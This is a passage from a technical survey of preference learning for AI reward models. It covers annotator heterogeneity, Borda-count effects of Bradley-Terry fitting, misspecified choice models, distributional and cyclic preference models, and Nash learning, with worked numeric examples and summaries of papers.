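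Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices may come from several consistent rankings. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models predicted choices on new pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The rankings don't always represent different values, since some language models also needed several for questions of fact. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third, nearly level with New York, in two of its rankings and 41st in the ranking it used most often.

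## Fitting one reward model to many people

Mixtures of rankings often predicted the AI judges' choices better than a single ranking did. They may suit human data too, because a preference dataset usually combines labels from dozens or hundreds of people. Developers usually fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the labels. That model can represent a split vote only by giving the two answers similar scores, as if one person kept changing their mind, even when the annotators want different things.

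### Careful and careless annotators

Pooling distorts the scores even if everyone has the same utilities. Suppose half the annotators have precision λ = 0.5 and the other half λ = 4. The last column shows a single logit curve that matches the pooled choices at a utility gap of 1.

| Utility gap | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 | Pooled choices | Single logit curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 98% | 80% | 80% |
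| 2 | 73% | over 99% | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 82% | over 99% | 91% | 99% |

When the gap is 1, the careful half already agree almost completely, so only the careless half can add much to the majority as the gap grows. The economist Russell Golman examined this problem for quantal response equilibrium in 2011. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

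Pooling does limited damage when annotators share the same utilities and differ only in precision. The share choosing the better answer still rises with the utility gap, but the curve is no longer logistic. The fitted scores keep the answers in the right order if annotators compare every pair equally often, but equal differences in score no longer represent equal differences in utility. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a variant of DPO that addresses this by learning how precision varies across the population.

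### The Borda count

Differences in preferences can also change the order. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

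The Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, even though A beats each rival head to head. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but 60% of annotators prefer A. An option's Borda count, named after an old voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

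Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry scores always rank options by Borda count under certain conditions. Annotators must compare every pair equally often, the number of labels must be unlimited, and the reward model must be free to give each option any score. (They also add a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit always exists.) Ignoring that penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to A's score is zero at the best fit, which gives

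Σ σ(score of A − score of B) = Σ P(A over B)

where both sums run over all of A's rivals B. Each option's predicted wins therefore add up to its actual wins. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by wins.

B may be the right choice in the example. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0, B is worth 1.4 on average and A only 1.2. But if A's supporters value it at 3 instead of 2, A's average rises to 1.8. A is then the best answer on average and the majority's choice in both of its comparisons, but the model still ranks B first because the labels haven't changed.

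The fitted order matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild extra condition. That seems reasonable for careless mistakes, but not for questions that divide people into camps. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 3.2 but loses 80% of comparisons. However, giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

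Borda counts also give annotators a reason to lie. In the three-answer example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them did so, B's average would fall below 60% and A would come first. Paid annotators may not care enough to try this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed defence called Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately proof against such manipulation.

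### Which answers people compare

As in Xing's example, the ranking can depend on how often annotators see each answer, because a win against a common answer counts for more. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two equally large groups of people.

| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With λ = 1 and A and B equally common, B comes first if C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but A comes first if C makes up 4%. This reversal happens even with unlimited data.

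To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues used the logit rule to estimate how much each political group favoured each response to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each response appeared in simulated comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top response for 136. But people answering a question about their plans to buy an electric car are describing themselves, not judging which response is better. The results therefore show that realistic patterns of disagreement can make the ranking fragile, but not how often this happens with AI outputs.

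### What anonymous labels can't reveal

Suppose 70% of labels favour A over B. Every annotator might pick A 70% of the time. Alternatively, 70% of annotators might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or 40% might always prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and guess. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. The cases call for different responses. A developer might average out the noise in the first, personalise the system in the second and ask people for more detail in the third.

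Asking annotators the same question twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. If half of them pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, two annotators chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, but one annotator asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. If everyone is unsure and picks A half the time, both figures are 50%. This assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, so the repeats should be well spaced. Repeats still can't separate a noisy preference from no preference. To do that, annotators must be allowed to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data.

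Pairwise labels do not reveal the mix of preferences in a population, even when nobody makes mistakes. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Having each person rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations, because B is always in the middle in the first and A in the second. For this reason, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that identifying the mix requires preferences over three answers.

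Knowing who gave each label also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two labels from the same person lets a developer estimate how much people's utility gaps vary, and use this to partly correct DPO. If someone from every group labels each pair, an exact method is available. With two groups whose score gaps between A and B are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are

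σ(Δ₁)σ(Δ₂) / [σ(−Δ₁)σ(−Δ₂)] = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

The log odds among unanimous pairs are thus twice the average gap, so a developer can use them to maximise average utility. But this method discards every pair on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the right optimum must also discard those pairs.

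They tried the method on HH-RLHF prompts, relabelled by three simulated groups that preferred long, medium or short text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. They resampled the groups' choices for each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison does not account for the extra labels this required.

### Conflicting values within one person

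A single annotator can also have conflicting priorities. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who has no fixed way to trade them off. For example, someone might want a self-driving car to save as many people as possible and also to protect their family. If asked whether it should save 1,000 strangers or their mother, they may have no answer they would stand behind. If they are forced to choose, their choice looks the same as one from a person who doesn't care either way.

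Some priorities concern a whole set of decisions. For example, a person may want a rule not to harm one group disproportionately, so which group it should spare in one case depends on what it does in all the others. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can miss such priorities completely. People's answers may also look inconsistent if they make different guesses about the other cases.

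In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. The simulated people reported indecision as the model assumed, whereas real annotators might also use the option to avoid effort.

### Modelling each annotator's reliability

If annotators differ mainly in care, a developer can estimate a separate precision for each one:

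P(annotator i picks A over B) = σ(λᵢ[score of A − score of B])

An annotator with λᵢ near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative λᵢ tends to pick the worse option. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model by Xi Chen and colleagues, instead gives each annotator a probability of following the true scores and assumes that they otherwise follow the scores in reverse.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a faster way to estimate the scores and precisions together. They tested it on judgements of which of two faces was older and which of two passages was harder to read.

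| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Bradley-Terry accuracy | Crowd-BT | Shejole and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 250,249 | 4,091 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Passages | 11,763 | 624 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The gains are small, perhaps partly because the face dataset already excluded people who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all annotators, the plain Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate, while the models with separate precisions lost less accuracy.

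Both tasks have a right answer, so disagreement with the truth is error. The same model could do harm if applied to matters of taste or values. If 30% of annotators consistently want the opposite of what the rest want, the best fit may give the minority a negative precision. The model would then count their labels as further evidence for the majority's view.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, doesn't require knowing who the annotators are. The reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, so that

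P(A over B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²])

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An answer that wins close to half its comparisons against both good and bad rivals gets a wide spread. Another version estimates a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models did not receive this information. When the normal version was trained on helpfulness labels alone, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both. Developers can therefore use a low figure as a warning that their labels may mix different standards.

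The spread can also be used to choose answers more cautiously. The cautious versions of the reward models score an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
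|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since without it the new models did worse than the standard one. Caution has a drawback in other settings. A wide spread can come from noise, a mixture of instructions or a real difference in values, and a cautious system would avoid an answer that some people love and others dislike, even when the people asking would love it.

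### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far training on pooled comparisons can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the logit rule with the same λ. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

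(λ/2) × [1 + exp(−λ)] / [1 − exp(−λ)]

when there are many possible answers. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of the usual pooled method is at most the square of this.

| λ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the pooled method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference raises an answer's win rate only slightly more than a fairly strong one. Suppose λ = 5 and 11% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 89% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.05. Every pair of answers splits almost 50–50, so the labels don't single out A, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other answer. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too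 much influence and strong ones too little.

With a KL penalty, the pooled method's worst case grows exponentially with λ. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy hardly ever gives. To fit those comparisons well, the reward model scores the two answers the policy must choose between less accurately. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch between the compared answers and the reference policy's answers causes the exponential loss. If the compared answers come from the reference policy, a version of the pooled method that limits extreme rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. InstructGPT was fairly close to this condition because its contractors ranked the model's own outputs. Training a new system on an old public dataset may be much further from it.

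These are worst cases, and they depend on comparing one person's utilities with another's. Choices alone can't distinguish caring more from choosing more carefully. Giving everyone the same λ avoids this problem by assuming that everyone chooses equally carefully. If careful annotators don't care more, even a method that recovered every person's scores perfectly would give careful annotators too much weight in the average.

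### Groups and individuals

A policy that uses information about each user can do better than one that treats everyone the same. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Treating everyone the same gives an average utility of 0.5, and giving each user the answer they value gives an average of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. The groups can overlap, and each group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population.

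A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a game-based method that served everyone the same mix. The method requires knowing which groups users belong to, and groups unrelated to preferences don't improve the worst-case guarantee.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead learn the groups from the labels, with a mixture version of DPO. Shirali and colleagues object that this kind of training is complex and isn't guaranteed to find the right groups.

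Another approach adapts the reward model to each new user from a few of that user's choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple transformer can remain biased however many choices it sees, and they correct the bias by adding response times. The bias comes from their simplified network, since enough varied choices by one person who follows the logit rule would reveal that person's scores up to an additive constant.

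### When data are scarce

People rarely give enough labels for a developer to model them separately. If someone picks A over B in seven of ten trials, the estimated score gap is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.7. An accurate pooled estimate is a better guess for anyone whose true gap lies within about 0.7 of the average. Annotators usually judge each pair only once, which strengthens the case for pooling. In Shejole and colleagues' simulations, models with a separate precision for each annotator became less accurate when data were sparse.

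Small groups have the same problem. Under Brodkey and colleagues' bound, reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many total comparisons as for one that makes up 10%. Developers can compromise by pulling each estimate towards the average and letting it move away as evidence accumulates. Shejole and colleagues do this mildly by starting from a bell-shaped distribution of precisions.

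Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better even with plenty of data, for instance when a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

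## What a wrong choice model does to training, and what can replace it

A developer who trains one reward model for everyone still has to choose a formula that links the model's scores to people's choices. If people choose in a way the formula can't represent, the formula is misspecified. Some of the resulting errors only make the gaps between scores too large or too small. Others make the model score a worse answer above a better one, which usually does more damage.

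### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. Predicting choice probabilities is harder, and unnecessary if the aim is to find the best answer. They assume only that annotators are more likely to choose the better of two answers when the gap in quality is larger. The logistic function, probit and many other curves satisfy this assumption.

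Sun and colleagues' alternative is a classifier that predicts whether a single answer won its comparison. The predicted log odds of winning serve as the answer's score. They compared this classifier with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs on prompts from HH-RLHF. An existing reward model supplied the true scores and simulated the human annotators, including their mistakes. Each trained model then picked the answer it scored highest out of 500 for a prompt. The classifier's picks were generally better, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

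Picking the best of 500 answers uses only their order, so this test could not detect harm from gaps between rewards being the wrong size. A policy trained with a KL penalty does depend on those gaps, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β). The earlier example has true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. Net value is the average true reward minus the penalty.

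| Learned rewards for A, B, C | A | B | C | Average true reward | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (correct) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.47 |
| 2, 0.1, 0 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| 0, 1, 2 (reversed) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

In the middle two rows, the learned rewards rank the answers correctly but get the gaps between them wrong, which lowers the average true reward only a little. When the ranking is right, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises with its true reward, so the average true reward can't fall below the reference policy's 1.30. Reversing the ranking cuts the average true reward in half.

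This protection applies to one prompt at a time. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so one change can improve some answers and worsen others. Suppose a change adds 1 to the true reward on one prompt and subtracts 3 on another. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores the loss of 3 as a loss of only 0.5 would rate this change as an improvement.

The link function can also change how two answers rank when annotators have never compared them directly. Suppose A beats D 95% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats D 80% of the time. With the logistic function, A's lead over D is 2.94 and B's is 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77, so A ranks first. With probit, A's lead is 1.64 and B's is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, so B ranks first. Reward models rely heavily on such indirect comparisons because annotators typically see each answer only once.

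Arya and Ong (2026), in *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits*, find a similar limit when a system repeatedly chooses between two actions and sees only the result of the one it chose. The better action is the same under any increasing link, but the link's shape affects whether a system that always takes the action it currently thinks best will learn when to choose each one.

Sun and colleagues also suggest asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. In their simulations, this improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. It could in principle also determine the unknown constant for each prompt. But people may not know how to compare answers to unrelated prompts. And if the simulated annotator had learned only from comparisons within prompts, its judgements across prompts would also depend on arbitrary constants.

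### Unanimous labels

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what happens to the policy when everyone prefers A to B and the Bradley-Terry scores move apart without limit. They wrote the training objective as

average of Ψ(p) − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to a rival answer from the comparison data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, RLHF and DPO both amount to setting Ψ(p) to the log odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Raising p from 50% to 60% then adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

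At p = 1 the log odds are infinite, so the best policy never gives answer B, whatever the value of β. This matters in practice because small samples are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model gives some protection because in practice it underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection.

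Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a method, IPO, that sets Ψ(p) = p, so the reward is a win rate and can't exceed 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which are equally common in the comparison data and under the reference policy, and everyone prefers A. If a tie between identical answers counts as half a win, A wins 75% of the time against a randomly drawn answer and B wins 25%. The best policy then gives A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1, 92% at β = 0.2 and 99% at β = 0.1. The penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference, even though the labels are unanimous. In their tests on simple artificial problems, IPO did better than DPO.

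The bounded reward also has drawbacks. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's solution depends on how developers sample the pairs and on the reference policy, as well as on people's preferences. If all answers are sampled equally often, ranking them by win rate is the same as ranking them by Borda count, so IPO can still favor another answer over one that beats every other answer head to head.

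IPO also doesn't fully control how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Its loss restrains only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, so it allows likelihood displacement, as DPO does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the solution is unique if the comparisons cover every answer the reference policy can give, but no dataset of long answers comes close to covering them all.

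### Picking from more than two answers

IIA causes errors in training when annotators pick their favourite from three or more answers and the developer fits the logit rule to their choices. Suppose 60% of people like short answers, 40% like long ones, and nobody distinguishes between answers of the same length. If annotators see two short answers and a long one, each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the long one gets 40%. The logit rule therefore gives the long answer a score 0.29 higher than each short one, although most people prefer short answers. With one answer of each length, the short one would correctly score 0.41 higher.

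*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the trained policy ends up giving only long answers if the short ones have too little support. In this analysis, the weight of the data grows relative to the KL penalty as more choices come in. The threshold for support depends on how many answers each query shows and how often the reference policy writes short ones. If it does so 80% of the time, the threshold is 50% for pairs, 60% for sets of three, 66% for sets of four and 78% for sets of ten. A reference policy that already favours what the majority wants makes the failure more likely, because the short answers then compete with each other more often.

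They also trained a reward model on 800 queries about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each training query had one answer from each model, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of choices on test pairs. When each training query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy on the same test fell below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but they split those choices among three answers, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer at 30%. The experiment used one prompt and no human choices, though McFadden's bus example suggests that people would split their choices similarly.

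Full rankings, like those InstructGPT's contractors gave, avoid this problem. If 60% of annotators rank both short answers above the long one, each short answer still wins 60% of its comparisons with the long one when the developer splits the rankings into pairs. Recording only each annotator's favourite and pairing it with each rejected answer doesn't help. If the 60% split evenly between the short answers, the long answer would beat each of them by 40 to 30.

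Some training methods fail even with pairs. In inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, the reward for an answer is its log probability under the policy. To match a 60–40 split in favour of short answers, the policy must make each short answer 1.5 times as likely as each long one. If there are ten ways to word each kind of answer, the policy gives a short answer 60% of the time, as intended. But if there are 100 ways to word the long answer, it gives a short one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers in practice, since a longer message usually has more possible wordings.

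### Wrong assumptions about people

Small errors in the assumed model of choice can have large effects when one answer nearly always wins. Suppose A's true lead over D is 6.9, so with λ = 1 annotators choose A 99.9% of the time. If they click at random in 2% of comparisons, A's share falls by one percentage point, to 98.9%, and a plain logit model gives an estimated lead of only 4.5. If B's true lead over D is 5 and annotators make no such slips when comparing B with D, the model will wrongly rank B above A.

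Such extreme cases needn't be typical. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so better models of people should give better rewards. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

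In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), the logit rule's assumption of noisy but otherwise rational choice greatly harmed inference when the simulated person was irrational in some other way, such as planning only a short distance ahead. In many cases, though, assuming the right type of irrationality was enough, even with the wrong parameter. A developer may therefore gain more from finding out what kind of mistakes annotators make than from estimating λ precisely.

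No amount of behaviour can fully determine both what people value and how they choose. Someone who picks A over B 88% of the time may value A more by 2 and have λ = 1. They may instead value B more by 2 and have λ = −1, meaning they tend to pick what they like less. Or they may value both equally and have a habit of picking A. All three explanations fit the same choices. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality, and that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Ruling out a negative λ is sensible, but the reason has to come from other knowledge about people.

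### Estimating the link from data

A developer who suspects the logistic function is wrong can try to learn the right curve along with the policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes that each answer has a reward and that the chance of choosing A over B rises with A's reward minus B's, but it does not assume a shape for the curve. As in DPO, the method computes each answer's score from the policy's own probabilities.

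Comparisons among three answers can reveal the curve because differences in reward must add up. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The difference in reward between A and C must be twice the difference between A and B, so doubling the difference raises the win rate from 70% to 80%. On a logistic curve, it would rise to 84%. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the whole curve except for its scale.

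The scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the developer sets a limit in advance on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Doubling every reward then has no effect, because the developer also has to double β to stay within the limit. But multiplying some gaps between rewards by more than others would change the policy, which is why Kallus needs more than the correct order of rewards.

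Kallus proposes three ways to train the policy.

| Method | What it does about the curve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Fits the best increasing curve to each candidate policy | The loss changes abruptly, which makes training harder |
| Orthogonalising | Estimates the curve by smoothing the labels against the score gaps | It can learn the scores upside down, so the developer must check their sign |
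| Ranking | Requires larger score gaps where the first answer won than where it lost, with no curve to fit | It may need more data, and the practical version uses a logistic approximation |

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, Kallus started from a logistic curve and gradually changed its shape. In the most extreme version, annotators chose almost at random when the gap was small and almost without error when it was large. DPO and the three new methods all did well with the logistic curve. As the curve changed, DPO's policies earned less reward, and the ranking method also got worse, though more slowly at first. The orthogonalising method did best throughout. The profiling method did less well, but its performance stayed nearly constant.

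A test with a small Qwen3 language model gave similar results. It used 5,000 prompts and took another reward model's scores as the true rewards, so the preferences were again simulated. The orthogonalising and profiling methods were noisy, and the ranking method was the most stable of the three. Kallus ran this test only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

These experiments change the curve while keeping the rewards the same, so they isolate the effect of the link. They don't show that real annotators' choices follow such a curve. Hoelzemann and colleagues found fewer moderate errors than the logistic function predicts, but the most distorted curve in the simulations makes moderate errors common. The benefit for human data could therefore be quite different.

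An estimated link still can't fit preference cycles or other violations of strong transitivity, and it is the same for easy and hard comparisons. Kallus considers letting the link vary between pairs, but choices then reveal little more than which answer is better, which is generally not enough to determine the best policy.

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, handle an unknown curve differently, using a measured quantity that shifts the odds smoothly and varies enough to make either side the favorite, even in a lopsided contest. In sport, this might be the difference between two teams' winning rates last season. Comparisons of AI answers rarely include such a quantity.

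### Preference models that allow cycles

A model can represent cycles if it reads both answers together and predicts the winner. But it has to run once for every pair, or 4,950 times for 100 answers. The General Preference Model reduces the number of runs by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score.

In its simplest version, each answer is an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and the log odds of A over B equal the sine of the angle from A to B. If the arrows for A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time (log odds of 0.87). No fourth answer can beat all three, because their arrows would all have to lie less than 180 degrees ahead of its own, and they are too spread out to fit within half a circle.

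Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proved that longer lists remove this restriction for some cycles but never for all of them. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

log odds of A over B = score of A − score of B + cyclic term

If the cyclic term stays between −1 and 1, a fourth answer that scores 2 higher than the other three beats each of them at least 73% of the time. The other three can still form a cycle. The hybrid model needs only slightly more computation than the General Preference Model, because it produces just one extra number per answer.

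Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid model consistently outperformed both the Bradley-Terry model and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2. With a small Gemma model as the base, the improvement was 1.23%. The hybrid model did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers. Since ties aren't cycles, this result may come from the model's greater flexibility. There may also be little cyclic structure to find, since the Arena votes were close to what a Bradley-Terry model would produce.

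### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

If preferences can form cycles, there may be no best answer, so the policy needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns training into a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. IPO instead maximises the win rate against a fixed set of rivals.

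Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that a win rate is the right measure in any case. They prove that it is the only kind of evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how common each answer is in the data. They count RLHF and Nash learning, but not DPO, among the methods that optimise a win rate.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning approximates a voting rule called a maximal lottery. The rule assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would beat them in a majority vote, on average. In one of their examples, which has the same rankings as the earlier Borda count example, 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Bradley-Terry model puts B first, but the maximal lottery always picks A, the majority's choice. Removing C would change the Borda winner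 from B to A without affecting the lottery.

If there is a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several answers. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Each answer wins half the time against this mixture, so no rival has an advantage over it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would score B and C equally and put A last, even though the lottery picks A twice as often as C.

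A maximal lottery follows the majority and ignores how strongly people feel. In the college admissions example, it would always leave out the information about Pell Grants, because 80% of users slightly prefer not to see it. However, Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest worst-case distortion of any method when there are many possible answers, and that this guarantee still holds with a KL penalty.

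Nash learning still depends on the model that predicts people's choices. If that model is Bradley-Terry, the highest-scoring answer beats every other answer, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the Borda count example, it would give B. A developer who wants the benefits of a maximal lottery therefore has to replace both the Bradley-Terry model and the training method.

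### The choice model or the training method?

This also makes the gains in published comparisons hard to attribute. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with their hybrid model and a new form of self-play, in which the policy's answers compete. Training relies mainly on the ordinary scores at first and gradually brings in the cyclic term. With the small Gemma model as the preference model, the policy reached win rates of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for answer length) and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. It clearly outperformed policies trained with an earlier self-play method, SPPO, using either a Bradley-Terry model or the General Preference Model.

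That comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule. The gradual schedule might help even if people's preferences contain no cycles, for instance by making early training more stable. Both benchmarks also use AI models as judges, and their choices may be inconsistent in ways that people's aren't. A cleaner experiment would train policies with every combination of preference model and training method, then ask people to compare the answers.
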